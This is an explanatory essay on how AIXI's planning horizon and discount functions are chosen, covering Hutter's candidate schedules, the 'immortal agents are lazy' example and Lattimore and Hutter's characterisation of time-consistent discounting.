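# Discount functions and planning horizons: part of an agent's goals or of its intelligence?

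## How AIXI separates learning from reward, and why it needs a horizon

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 to describe what a machine should do if it had unlimited computing power and no prior knowledge of its environment. One part of the model predicts the environment and searches for the best actions, and the other is a stream of numerical rewards. It is natural to think of the first part as the agent's intelligence and the second as its goal. But before AIXI can choose an action, someone has to decide how far into the future rewards count, or choose a discount function, which sets how much less a late reward counts than an early one. People disagree about whether that decision belongs to the agent's goal or to its intelligence.

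AIXI is useful as an upper limit, but nobody can run it because no algorithm can calculate its choices exactly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, describes AIXI as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. The report compares the gap between the theory and working systems to the gap between thermodynamics and a recipe for building an engine.

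### The loop of actions, observations and rewards

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents that learn by trial and error from numerical feedback. At each time step $k$, the agent takes an action $a_k$, and the environment responds with an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, usually a number between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. An environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward for every history and action. These probabilities can depend on the whole history, so an early mistake can have effects much later.

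*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the loop with a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. In each round, a right guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong guess earns 0. With fair coins, the policy of always guessing one head earns 1/2 per round on average, against 1/4 for always guessing none or always guessing two. If the coins have an unknown bias, the player does better by counting heads for a while and then adjusting the guess. That strategy is still a single policy, because a policy gives an action for each history, including histories with unusually many heads. The definition therefore needs no separate component for learning.

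The rewards come from outside the agent. Legg and Hutter point out that the agent's goal is fixed in the narrow sense that it always tries to get reward, but flexible in a broader sense because the environment determines what earns reward, for example winning a game or solving a puzzle.

### From a known environment to an unknown one

The expected value of a policy is the total reward it earns from now until some last step, averaged over everything the environment might do and weighted by probability. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) defines AIμ as the agent that knows the true environment, written μ, and follows the policy with the highest expected value in it. Because AIμ already knows μ, it has nothing to learn and only has to plan.

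The agent plans backwards from the last step, where the best action is the one with the highest expected reward. One step earlier, it considers every observation and reward that could follow each action. It adds to each reward the expected reward of the best final action, averages the totals for each action over the possible outcomes, and chooses the action with the highest average. Repeating this back to the present produces a tree in which the agent's choices alternate with the environment's responses.

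Hutter uses chess to show why the agent has to look ahead. Suppose each step is one move and the only reward is a 1 at the end of a won game. An agent that maximises only the next reward will play very badly, since almost every move earns nothing immediately. An agent that looks much further ahead than a typical game lasts will try to win, and to do so quickly to fit in more games.

AIXI is what remains when the agent does not know μ. In place of μ it uses a mixture, ξ, over all computable environments. Every computer program $q$ that could turn the agent's actions into observations and rewards is a candidate environment, and it receives a weight of 2 to the minus its length $\ell(q)$ in bits:

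$$\xi(o_1r_1\dots o_kr_k \mid a_1\dots a_k)=\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\dots a_k)=o_1r_1\dots o_kr_k}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The sum runs over the programs that would have produced exactly these observations and rewards in response to these actions. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a 10-bit program starts with eight times the weight of a 13-bit one. Programs that the history contradicts drop out, and the rest keep their relative weights. This weighting is a quantitative form of Occam's razor. Ray Solomonoff developed it in the 1960s for prediction without actions, and proved that such predictions converge on the true probabilities whenever those are computable. A similar result holds for AIXI, but only along the path it actually takes, so it can stay wrong about actions it never tries.

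Putting ξ into the planning procedure gives AIXI's choice at step $k$:

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{o_{k+1}r_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_{m_k}}\sum_{o_{m_k}r_{m_k}}\big(r_k+\dots+r_{m_k}\big)\,\xi(o_kr_k\dots o_{m_k}r_{m_k}\mid \text{history},\,a_k\dots a_{m_k})$$

Each "max" is a choice by the agent. Each sum is an average over what the environment might return, weighted by the probabilities ξ assigns given the history so far. The bracket contains the rewards the agent adds up, and $m_k$ is the last step it takes into account. The same formula also makes AIXI explore. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI tries something uncertain when the information is likely to bring more reward later, and stops exploring once it is sure enough of its environment.

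### Keeping the learner and swapping the reward

Philosophers have used this formula's separation of prediction and planning from reward. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) formulates the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on its final goals, meaning the things it pursues for their own sake. For example, a highly intelligent agent could care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. By intelligence Bostrom means roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general".

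Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version: highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any final goal. It excludes goals too complicated for an agent to handle and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. In the purely theoretical case, the argument that such agents can exist rests on AIXI. Any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal that gives reward when the world is as the goal requires. AIXI is in theory the best agent at maximising a reward signal, and it works with any reward signal. So for each measurable goal there is an ideal agent that pursues it, and these agents share the same learner and differ only in their reward signal.

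The obvious objection is that AIXI is impossible to build. Armstrong grants this and adds a second step, in which an agent with AIXI's impossible resources and some goal has to design a machine that could exist in our universe and would serve that goal. If the designer could succeed, the machine is possible even if the designer is not. I think the argument now depends mostly on whether the designer could succeed, which AIXI itself doesn't establish.

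Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* describes a different limit. AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with bounded computing time and program length, can only care about its sensory inputs, such as a reward signal. It would be hard to redesign it to care about making diamonds in the outside world. Yudkowsky does not count this against the thesis, which requires only one suitable agent among all possible designs. Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has since loosened the restriction by replacing the sum of rewards with a much wider class of utility functions, which assign a number to each possible history of interaction. This allows many more goals, though a history still contains only what the agent has done and perceived.

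AIXI's formula does not fix $m_k$, the last step whose reward the agent counts, and this gap matters more for the question of time. Swapping the reward signal therefore yields a definite agent only once $m_k$ has a value. Two copies of AIXI with the same ξ and the same reward signal can act differently because they stop counting rewards at different steps.

### Why the sum of rewards needs an end or weights

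An agent cannot avoid the choice by counting every future reward equally and without end, because the totals can be infinite. Suppose one policy earns 1 at every step and another earns 1/2. After $n$ steps the totals are $n$ and $n/2$, so the first policy is ahead. Over an endless future both totals are infinite, so comparing them cannot rank the policies. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives such infinite totals as one reason for using a weighted sum. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) also introduces discounting as a way around a "technical problem", but discounting changes what the agent does by making it put the present before the future.

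There are two standard repairs. The first is a horizon function, $m_k$, which gives the last step whose reward the agent counts when it chooses at step $k$. The last step may be a fixed date or may move forward as the agent ages. The second is a discount function, a list of weights $\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\dots$, none of them negative, whose sum is finite. The agent multiplies each reward by its weight before adding:

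$$V_k=\frac{1}{\Gamma_k}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_kr_k+\gamma_{k+1}r_{k+1}+\cdots\big],\qquad \Gamma_k=\gamma_k+\gamma_{k+1}+\cdots$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value, and dividing by $\Gamma_k$, the weight still to come, keeps the result between 0 and 1. Under this formula a constant reward of α has a value of exactly α, as Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, notes. The policy that earns 1 forever now beats the policy that earns 1/2 forever. A fixed last step is a special case, with weights of 1 up to that step and 0 afterwards. (Whether an agent sticks to its own plans, the question of time consistency, depends on how the weights change as it ages.)

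The most common choice is geometric discounting, $\gamma_k=\gamma^k$ for some number γ below 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60% of an immediate one, and a reward a hundred steps away for about 0.6%. There is no last step, but it is useful to have a figure for how far ahead such an agent effectively looks. Hutter defines the effective horizon as the number of steps after which no more than half of the remaining weight is left. Under geometric discounting a fraction $\gamma^h$ is left after $h$ steps, and setting this equal to 1/2 gives

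$$h=\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/\gamma)}\approx 13.5\quad\text{for }\gamma=0.95.$$

Legg and Hutter use 1/(1−γ) instead, which gives 20 steps for the same agent. Leike leaves the fraction open, and a horizon that covers all but 1% of the weight is 90 steps. These figures differ only because the definitions use different cutoffs. Rewards beyond an effective horizon still count, unlike rewards after $m_k$. About 36% of the weight lies beyond step 20, so a large reward there can still change what the agent does now.

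The choice of horizon does not always matter. Hutter shows that an agent that knows its environment and plays separate games of chess one after another will make the same moves with any horizon at least as long as the longest game. In other environments, the horizon changes which behaviour is better. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step, and another that explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 at every step. After 100 steps the totals are 90 and 36. The totals are equal at step 640, and by step 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900. The first agent therefore does better over a horizon of 500 steps but worse over 1,000. With geometric weights, and a steady 0.2 during the exploration, the explorer does better only if γ is above roughly 0.998.

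Even with every reward in these two streams known in advance, AIμ cannot choose between them until it has a horizon or a discount.

Hutter presents AIXI as a "parameter-free" theory but acknowledges in the same paper that the "only significant arbitrariness" in the model lies in the choice of the horizon function. Discounting does not remove this choice because, as he writes, "Every damping introduces a time scale". More than twenty years later, Genewein and colleagues write that the trade-off between near and distant rewards has "no unique optimal solution" when a task has no fixed end.

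The horizon is not the only significant choice, because Leike showed that an unlucky choice of the starting weights on environments can make AIXI misbehave drastically. Those weights are the agent's initial beliefs about the world, so they clearly belong to the learner. The horizon is harder to place. In AIXI's formula, $m_k$ marks the end of the sum $r_k+\dots+r_{m_k}$ and so determines which rewards count, which makes it look like part of the goal. But it also looks like part of the intelligence, because it marks the last "max" and so determines how many moves ahead the agent plans.

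## The horizons and discount schedules proposed for AIXI

Between 2000 and 2006 Hutter considered most of the possible ways to choose the horizon or discount function that AIXI's formula leaves open. He wanted one rule that would work for every problem, from chess to driving, so he set aside horizons that suit a single problem. He had no clear favourite in 2000, favoured one discount function in 2003 and advocated a different one in 2006.

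The table lists the candidates. Effective horizons are calculated using Hutter's cutoff of half the remaining weight. $K(k)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the number $k$.

| Schedule | Weight on the reward at step $k$ | Effective horizon at step $k$ | What it buys | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to step $m$, then 0 | $(m-k+1)/2$ | The highest total reward over the lifetime | Someone has to know $m$ in advance |
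| Moving window | 1 for the next $h$ steps, then 0 | $h/2$ | A small search tree | The agent may never carry out its plans |
| Geometric | $\gamma^k$ | $\ln 2/\ln(1/\gamma)$ | Simplicity, and plans that hold | The same limit on foresight at every age |
| Quadratic | $1/(k(k+1))$ | $k$ | Foresight that grows with age | A very short-sighted start |
| Power | $k^{-1-\varepsilon}$ | about $(2^{1/\varepsilon}-1)k$ | The same growth at an adjustable rate | Someone has to justify $\varepsilon$ |
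| Near-harmonic | $1/(k\ln^2 k)$ | about $k^2$ | Faster growth still | Plans that far outrun experience |
| Universal | $2^{-K(k)}$ | grows faster than any computable function | Room to imitate more impatient schedules | Nobody can compute the weights |
| Infinite limit | 1 at every step | none | No time parameter | The agent may earn nothing |
| Average reward | equal at every step | none | No time parameter | Any finite stretch of time counts for nothing |

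### A fixed lifetime and a moving window

If an agent will run for exactly $m$ steps, it makes sense to count every reward up to step $m$ equally and none after it. But as Hutter notes, people rarely know $m$. How long they are willing to run a machine usually depends on how well it performs. Equal weights also make the agent indifferent between getting good results now and getting them near the end, whereas its operator may prefer a slightly worse answer sooner.

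A fixed lifetime also makes the agent look furthest ahead when it knows least. With a lifetime of 1,000 steps, the effective horizon is 500 at the start and 50 when 100 steps remain. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, raised a related objection to very long horizons. He had proved that the mixture ξ approximates the true environment well only when the agent's history is much longer than the stretch it is planning for. With a large fixed lifetime, that condition holds only near the end, and with an unlimited one it never holds. He suggested in reply that predictions about the distant future may be so unreliable that they act like random noise and hardly affect the present choice, but he could prove this only for environments made up of independent episodes, such as separate games.

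With a moving window, the agent always plans over $h$ steps, so the last step it considers at step $k$ is $m_k=k+h-1$. Chess programs often work this way, searching a limited number of moves ahead and using an estimate of the final position in place of later rewards. This keeps the search manageable, but the agent can change its plan at every step and never carry it out. A growing window does not solve this problem. Hutter warns in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that an agent whose window at step $k$ reaches to step $k^2$, such as step 100 at step 10, can perform very poorly.

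### The time scale inside geometric discounting

Geometric discounting needs no last step, and an agent that uses it keeps to its plans. The weights also have a natural interpretation if γ is the agent's chance of surviving each step. Hutter nevertheless called geometric discounting "no real solution" in 2000.

His reason was that γ introduces a time scale. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.999 lengthens the effective horizon from 13.5 steps to about 693, and γ can't be interpreted without knowing the length of a step. If an engineer rebuilds an agent to act ten times as often, the engineer must raise γ from 0.95 to about 0.995 to keep the agent's preferences about minutes and hours unchanged. Setting γ therefore involves choosing a length of time, just as setting a lifetime does.

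For any fixed horizon, some task needs a longer one. Hutter gives the example that an effective horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. A fixed horizon also limits learning. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. For any discount factor γ below 1, the policy that is best by the agent's own weights can settle permanently on the worse machine, because most of the benefit of testing the other one would come too late to count for much. Moving γ closer to 1 reduces the problem, but in the limit the difficulties of an infinite sum return. Raising γ as the agent ages does not work either, because the agent would then stop following its own earlier plans.

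### Weights that make an agent more farsighted with age

There is a consistent way to get a growing horizon, which is to attach weights to dates and let them fall more slowly than any geometric sequence. Quadratic weights show how this works. Because $1/(k(k+1))$ equals $1/k-1/(k+1)$, the terms cancel in pairs when added, and the weight still to come at step $k$ is

$$\Gamma_k=\frac{1}{k}.$$

The discount weights from step $k$ onward sum to $1/k$. After another $h$ steps, the remaining weights sum to $1/(k+h)$, which is half as much when $h=k$. The effective horizon is therefore 10 steps at step 10 and 1,000 steps at step 1,000. The weight at step $k+1$ is $k/(k+2)$ times the weight at step $k$, so the agent discounts a one-step delay by about 17% at step 10 and by 0.2% at step 1,000.

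Power weights have no built-in unit of time, so the agent's age sets the time scale of discounting, as γ does under geometric weights. Under quadratic weights, a reward at twice the agent's present age counts for about a quarter as much as one now, whether that means step 20 seen from step 10 or step 20,000 seen from step 10,000. Under geometric weights with γ = 0.95, a reward's weight falls by a factor of 1.7 between steps 10 and 20, and by a factor of about $10^{22}$ between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

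Legg and Hutter's two reward streams show how this affects a choice. The first gives a reward of 0.9 at every step, and the second gives 0.2 during 80 steps of exploration and 1.0 afterwards. If an agent with quadratic weights faces this choice at step $k$, the exploration accounts for $80/(k+80)$ of the remaining weight, so the second stream's weighted average reward is $(k+16)/(k+80)$. This exceeds 0.9 when $k$ is above 560. The same agent therefore takes the steady 0.9 if the choice comes early in its life and explores if it comes later, with no change in its weights.

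Hutter found this somewhat appealing because people aged $k$ usually seem not to plan more than about $k$ years ahead. He gives no data for this impression, which fits a ten-year-old better than an eighty-year-old.

The drawback of quadratic weights is that they make the agent very impatient early in its life. Hutter describes an environment in which the agent can collect a single reward, worth $(k-1)/k$ if it acts at step $k$, so the reward approaches 1 the longer it waits. With quadratic weights the agent acts at step 2 and gets 0.5, while an agent with γ = 0.95 waits until step 5 and gets 0.8.

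The clock's starting point and the exponent are also arbitrary choices. A copy of the agent that starts at step 1,000 has a horizon of 1,000 steps from the outset. At step 100, weights of $k^{-2}$ give an effective horizon of about 100 steps, $k^{-1.5}$ about 300, and $k^{-1.1}$ more than 100,000. Hutter acknowledged in 2003 that a horizon equal to anything other than a modest multiple of the agent's age would need its own justification.

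A growing horizon gives the agent room to learn. In his paper on self-optimizing policies, Hutter considers environments in which the next observation depends only on the current one and the agent's action, and in which some policy keeps returning to every possible situation, so no mistake is permanent. He proves that if the ratio of each discount weight to the one before tends to 1, an agent that plans with a mixture over a list of such environments eventually does as well as one that knows the true environment. Quadratic weights meet this condition, but geometric weights do not.

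The proof depends on how much of its remaining weight an agent gives up when it experiments. At step 100,000, an agent with quadratic weights can spend 1,000 steps trying actions at random and give up only about 1% of that weight. For an agent with γ = 0.95, those 1,000 steps hold practically all the remaining weight.

Near-harmonic weights, $1/(k\ln^2k)$, fall almost as slowly as weights can while keeping a finite sum, since the sum of plain harmonic weights, $1/k$, is already infinite. They give an effective horizon of about the square of the agent's age, or some 10,000 steps at step 100. The objection of 2000 applies fully here, because the agent plans over periods far longer than its experience so far.

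### The universal discount

In his 2003 paper Hutter conceded that power discounting "might serve all needs" in practice, but limiting the horizon from the very beginning made him uncomfortable. He preferred the universal discount, $\gamma_k=2^{-K(k)}$, which uses the same measure of simplicity that AIXI applies to environments. A step with a short description gets a large weight, however distant it is. The number $2^{1000}$ has a short program, whereas most numbers of that size need a program of about 1,000 bits, so a reward at step $2^{1000}$ counts for vastly more than a reward at a typical step nearby. The weights sum to at most 1, but the heavily weighted steps scattered through the distant future make the effective horizon grow faster than any computable function.

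Hutter defends this schedule by arguing that the designer can still choose a more impatient one. After weighting, a reward at step $k$ can lie anywhere between 0 and $2^{-K(k)}$. If a designer wants the agent to behave as if its weights were some other computable list $\gamma_k$ with a finite sum, some constant $c$ is small enough to keep $c\gamma_k$ below $2^{-K(k)}$ at every step. The designer then reduces the rewards so that they lie between 0 and $c\gamma_k$ after weighting. The constant scales every reward equally, so it doesn't affect the agent's decisions.

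A designer can make a patient agent act impatiently by changing its rewards, but cannot make an impatient agent act patiently this way. With geometric weights and γ = 0.95, the weight at step 1,000 is about $5\times10^{-23}$. A reward at that step would have to be larger than $10^{16}$ to count as much as a reward of 1 does under quadratic weights, and rewards cannot exceed 1. Under this scheme, the designer adds any impatience beyond the universal minimum through the reward signal, which AIXI's usual division assigns to the goal.

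The argument is limited because no algorithm computes $K(k)$, so if the agent applies the weights itself, the designer cannot work out exactly how much to shrink a reward. The value of $K(k)$ also depends on the programming language, but changing the language alters the weights by at most a constant factor.

An endless horizon makes AIXI harder to approximate even when the weights are computable. Some problems that no program can solve are still "limit computable", meaning that a program can keep revising its output until it settles on the right answer, but can never confirm that the answer is final. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that AIXI, by default, is not even limit computable. One reason is that it is hard to determine whether two actions have exactly the same value. The other reason applies only to an infinite, discounted horizon, so a fixed lifetime avoids it.

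### Why immortal agents are lazy

The most direct way to remove the horizon is to let it go to infinity. Total rewards may then be infinite, but Hutter found a construction that avoids comparing them. Each finite lifetime has a best next action. Because the agent has only finitely many actions, at least one is best for arbitrarily long lifetimes, and the agent takes such an action. This version of AIXI always has a next action and needs no time parameter, but it can behave as badly as possible.

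In Hutter's example, an agent that works $\sqrt{l}$ days in a row earns $l$ days of holiday. Its reward is 0 for each day of work and 1 for each day of holiday. If the agent lives for $m$ days, its best plan is to work for $s$ days and then rest for $s^2$ days, where $s+s^2=m$. With a lifetime of 110 days, it works for 10 and rests for 100, for a total reward of 100. Shorter spells of work earn less holiday per day worked, because the length of the holiday grows with the square of the length of the spell. If the agent alternates 2 days of work with 4 days of rest, it earns a reward on only two-thirds of its days, or about 73 in all.

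Now suppose the agent lives forever. After $s$ days of work it could take $s^2$ days off, but one more day of work would add $2s+1$ days of holiday. Working another day always looks worthwhile, so the agent works forever and earns 0. Hutter's heading for this is "Immortal agents are lazy", which better fits his other example, where the agent can collect a single reward, worth $(k-1)/k$ at step $k$. With a finite lifetime the agent waits until the last step to collect it, and with an infinite one it never acts.

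More knowledge would not help the agent in the holiday example, AIμ, because it knows the rule from the start. Hutter expects AIXI to discover the rule after some experimenting and then probably make the same mistake.

An immortal agent could do very well in this environment by working 1 day and resting 1, then working 2 and resting 4, then working 3 and resting 9, and so on. After ten rounds the agent has rested on 385 of 440 days, and the proportion keeps rising towards 1. Taking the limit of the best plans for longer and longer lifetimes doesn't produce this policy, because each plan starts with a longer spell of work than the last, so in the limit the agent only works.

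Any discount function with a finite sum prevents the total failure, because resting at some point is then worth more than never resting. How well the agent does still depends on the discount weights. With γ = 0.95, the best policy is to work 5 days and rest 25, repeatedly. That agent earns a reward on five-sixths of its days and never does better, because the longer holidays are too far beyond its effective horizon to be worth the extra work.

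### Average reward

An agent could instead maximise its average reward per step over an endless future. This average stays between 0 and 1, which avoids the problem of infinite totals. But the rewards from any finite number of steps don't affect it. In the holiday example, the policy with ever longer holidays has an average of 1 even if the agent first works for a million days for nothing, so an agent that cares only about the average has no reason to avoid those wasted days.

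One remedy is to break ties by comparing the differential gain, which adds up how far a policy's rewards lie above or below its long-run average. This works in some simple environments with recurring states. Hutter objects that the sum may not converge in the general environments AIXI must handle.

The average may not converge either. For example, a stream could have one reward of 1, then two of 0, four of 1, eight of 0, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The average is close to 1/3 at the end of each run of zeros and close to 2/3 at the end of each run of ones, so it keeps moving between these values.

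### When average and discounted reward agree

The two measures are closer than they look. In 2006 Hutter compared the average reward from step 1 to step $m$, as $m$ grows, with the discounted value from step $k$ onwards, as $k$ grows. He proved that if the weights never increase from one step to the next, and if both quantities settle on a limit, then the limits are equal:

$$\lim_{m\to\infty}\frac{r_1+\dots+r_m}{m}=\lim_{k\to\infty}\frac{\gamma_kr_k+\gamma_{k+1}r_{k+1}+\cdots}{\Gamma_k}$$

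This holds for every stream of bounded rewards, however irregular the environment that produces it.

Often only one of the two limits exists, either that of the average reward or that of the discounted value. Suppose rewards of 1 and 0 alternate. The average tends to 1/2, but with γ = 0.95 the discounted value alternates between 0.51 before a 1 and 0.49 before a 0. If the runs grow steadily longer (one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s), the average still tends to 1/2, but the value under geometric discounting swings almost all the way between 0 and 1, because the runs eventually become longer than the agent's effective horizon. Under quadratic weights, the effective horizon covers more and more runs as the agent ages, so the value converges to 1/2. For the stream with doubling runs, the average never converges, but the value under near-harmonic weights does.

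Hutter proved a theorem that generalizes these cases. If the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, the discounted value has a limit whenever the average does. If it grows at most in proportion to age, the average has a limit whenever the discounted value does. Power weights satisfy both conditions, so under them one limit exists exactly when the other does. This equivalence and the absence of a preset time scale led him to advocate quadratic discounting in 2006. The theorem does not cover the universal discount, which he chose in 2003, because its weights go up and down with the complexity of $k$.

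In the holiday example with quadratic weights, an agent that knows the rule can always choose, late in life, a spell of work that is long enough to earn a very long holiday but short compared with its age. The value of its best policy therefore tends to 1. By Hutter's result, its average reward does too, compared with five-sixths for the agent with γ = 0.95.

These two agents receive different rewards because they choose differently. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares two ways of scoring the same stream of rewards and guarantees nothing at any finite age. In Legg and Hutter's example of two streams, once the 80 steps of exploration are over, the second stream has a value of 1.0 and the first 0.9 under every discount function. At step 1, however, an agent with γ = 0.95 values the second stream at only about 0.21 and rejects it. Hutter remarks that convergence rates could be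 extracted from his proofs, but he states only the results for the limit.

### Whether the choice is marginal or central

In both 2000 and 2003, Hutter wrote that he was unsure how much the choice of horizon matters. It might be of marginal importance as long as the horizon is very large and has a short description, or it might be central to planning in any AI system. He suggested a horizon of $2^{2^{16}}$ steps, a number with 19,729 digits.

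His examples support both answers. An enormous horizon does no harm in his series of separate chess games. But in his holiday example, an agent with a lifetime of $2^{2^{16}}$ days would work for about $2^{32768}$ days before taking its first day off, so no one could distinguish it from an immortal agent.

Hutter suspected, without proof, that the infinite limit gives correct behaviour in a broad class of environments he called weakly separable. Roughly, what happens at one time in these environments does not depend too heavily on what happened long before, a condition the holiday rule may violate.

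Hutter's university course slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, still list the choice of horizon among the problems facing agents in unknown environments, next to a reminder that immortal agents are lazy. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) covers two decades of further work on the theory and includes algorithms that approximate AIXI. Its planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of examining all of them. In a task with no natural end, the programmer still has to decide how many steps each sampled future should last.

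## Lattimore and Hutter on time-consistent discounting

Agents with geometric or quadratic weights carry out their plans, but an agent with a moving window may keep revising its plan and never act on it. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter identified every way of discounting under which an agent keeps to its plans. They expanded the paper in *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014). Both versions let an agent's discounting change with age in any way, partly because people's discounting seems to change. Children plan a few months or at most a few years ahead, while adults also think about retirement.

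### A discount vector for every age

The usual model in economics, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1937, has a single list of weights for delays. A reward three steps away counts for the same fraction of an immediate one whether the agent is young or old. Lattimore and Hutter instead give the agent a separate list for every step at which it makes a choice. The list for step $k$ is the discount vector $d^k$, and its entry $d^k_t$ is the weight that the agent gives, at step $k$, to the reward at step $t$. At step $k$ the agent ranks policies by the expected value of

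$$d^k_k\,r_k+d^k_{k+1}\,r_{k+1}+d^k_{k+2}\,r_{k+2}+\cdots$$

The vectors form a discount matrix, with $d^k$ as column $k$. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) uses the same model for simulated agents.

A matrix is sliding if its weights depend only on the delay, so the agent uses the same list of weights at every time step. The alternative is to attach each weight to a fixed date. The table applies both methods to the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which economists often use to describe human choices. Past rewards have no entry because the agent can no longer affect them.

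| Reward at | Sliding, seen from step 1 | Sliding, from step 2 | Sliding, from step 3 | Dated, seen from step 1 | Dated, from step 2 | Dated, from step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1 | – | – | 1 | – | – |
| Step 2 | 1/2 | 1 | – | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| Step 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Step 4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Lattimore and Hutter call a discount matrix time consistent if, in every environment, any policy that is best under the weights of one step is also best, for the remaining choices, under the weights of any other step. An agent with such a matrix can recompute its best action at every step and will still follow its original plan.

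An agent can change course after a surprising observation without being inconsistent in this sense. A policy covers every possible history, so the agent can still be following the one it chose at the start. The definition concerns only changes of course that come from the discount weights.

### The characterisation theorem

A discount matrix is time consistent exactly when every later vector is a rescaled copy of the first one, from that age on. In symbols, for each step $k$ there has to be a positive number $\alpha_k$ such that

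$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^1_t\qquad\text{for all }t\ge k.$$

The agent may care more or less about the whole future as it ages, but the ratio between the weights of any two future dates must never change.

One direction of the proof is short. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

For the other direction, Lattimore and Hutter construct an environment in which the agent chooses between two rewards due at different times. The sliding weights in the table can illustrate this with an agent that, at step 2, can take a reward of 0.6 immediately or wait until step 3 for a reward of 1. At step 1, the smaller reward is worth 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.30 and the larger one 1/3, so the agent plans to wait. At step 2, the smaller reward is worth 0.6 and the larger one 1/2, so the agent takes the smaller one. With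 dated weights, the comparison is 0.30 against 0.33 at both steps, and the agent waits as planned.

The same construction works for any matrix that breaks the rule. An agent prefers a reward of $r$ at date $t_1$ to a reward of 1 at a later date $t_2$ whenever $r$ is larger than the ratio of the weight on $t_2$ to the weight on $t_1$. If this ratio is 2/3 at one age and 1/2 at another, then any $r$ between 1/2 and 2/3 makes the agent disagree with itself. A consistent matrix therefore cannot have two different ratios for the same pair of dates. (A separate step deals with weights of zero. If a date has no weight at one age and some weight at another, the agent is indifferent to a reward on that date at one age only.)

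Lattimore and Hutter mention a human example with the same structure. Many people would rather have \$50 in three years and three weeks than \$20 in three years, but would rather have \$20 now than \$50 in three weeks. Hyperbolic weights of 1/(1 + delay in weeks) reproduce this reversal. A person with these weights prefers the \$50 until one week before the \$20 is due, when both have a discounted value of \$10, and the \$20 after that.

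The theorem also explains why an agent cannot change γ as it ages and still keep to its plans. In *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023) describe an agent that can have a reward of 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. With γ = 0.95 at step 0, the agent values the later reward at 104.5 as of step 3, so it plans to wait. If γ has dropped to 0.75 by step 1, the later reward is worth only 82.5, and the agent changes its plan. The theorem requires the agent's discount vectors at different steps to be multiples of one another, and these are not, even though each is geometric.

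Hutter's formula for discounted value already had the required form, since dividing a single list of weights by $\Gamma_k$ is a rescaling with $\alpha_k=1/\Gamma_k$. The theorem shows that no other form of discounting is time-consistent. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) later uses this result as a definition, in which a time-consistent discount sequence is one list of non-negative weights with a finite sum.

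### Strotz's result on sliding discounts

Economists mostly studied sliding discounts, and they reached a narrower result much earlier. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a period and can reconsider the plan at any moment. He asked which discount functions would make the person confirm the original plan every time. If the weights depend only on delay, only geometric discounting does this.

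Lattimore and Hutter derive this from their theorem in a few lines. In a sliding matrix, the weight at step 2 on the reward at step $t+1$ equals the weight at step 1 on the reward at step $t$, because the delay is the same. In a consistent matrix, that weight also equals $\alpha_2$ times the weight at step 1 on the reward at step $t+1$. Therefore

$$d^1_t=d^2_{t+1}=\alpha_2\,d^1_{t+1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad d^1_{t+1}=\frac{1}{\alpha_2}\,d^1_t .$$

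Every weight is the same fraction of the one before it, which is geometric discounting with γ = $1/\alpha_2$.

Strotz explained the result with calendar years. Under geometric discounting, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so a person who divides consumption between those two years makes the same decision in either year. The result does not explain why anyone should discount in this special way, so Strotz went on to offer a reason. He argued that a person who cannot bind their later selves should plan as if they discounted geometrically, because those are the only plans they will carry out. His guess was that most people start life overvaluing whatever is near and that their upbringing teaches them to plan consistently. (He saw nothing patently irrational in a person whose best plan keeps changing. Whether reason requires consistency is a separate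 question.)

Strotz also distinguished between weighting a future pleasure by its delay and weighting it by its calendar date. A person may care more about drinking champagne on September 26 as the day gets closer, or may care about it because September 26 is their birthday. In his formula, delay enters through the discount function, and the date enters through the utility function, which measures how much the person enjoys consumption at each time. Hutter's quadratic weights depend on the date, so in Strotz's formula they would be part of the utility function, and an agent with those weights would not discount for delay at all. Lattimore and Hutter put both kinds of weight into the discount vector. The same preferences can therefore count as discounting in one formalism and as part of what the agent values in another.

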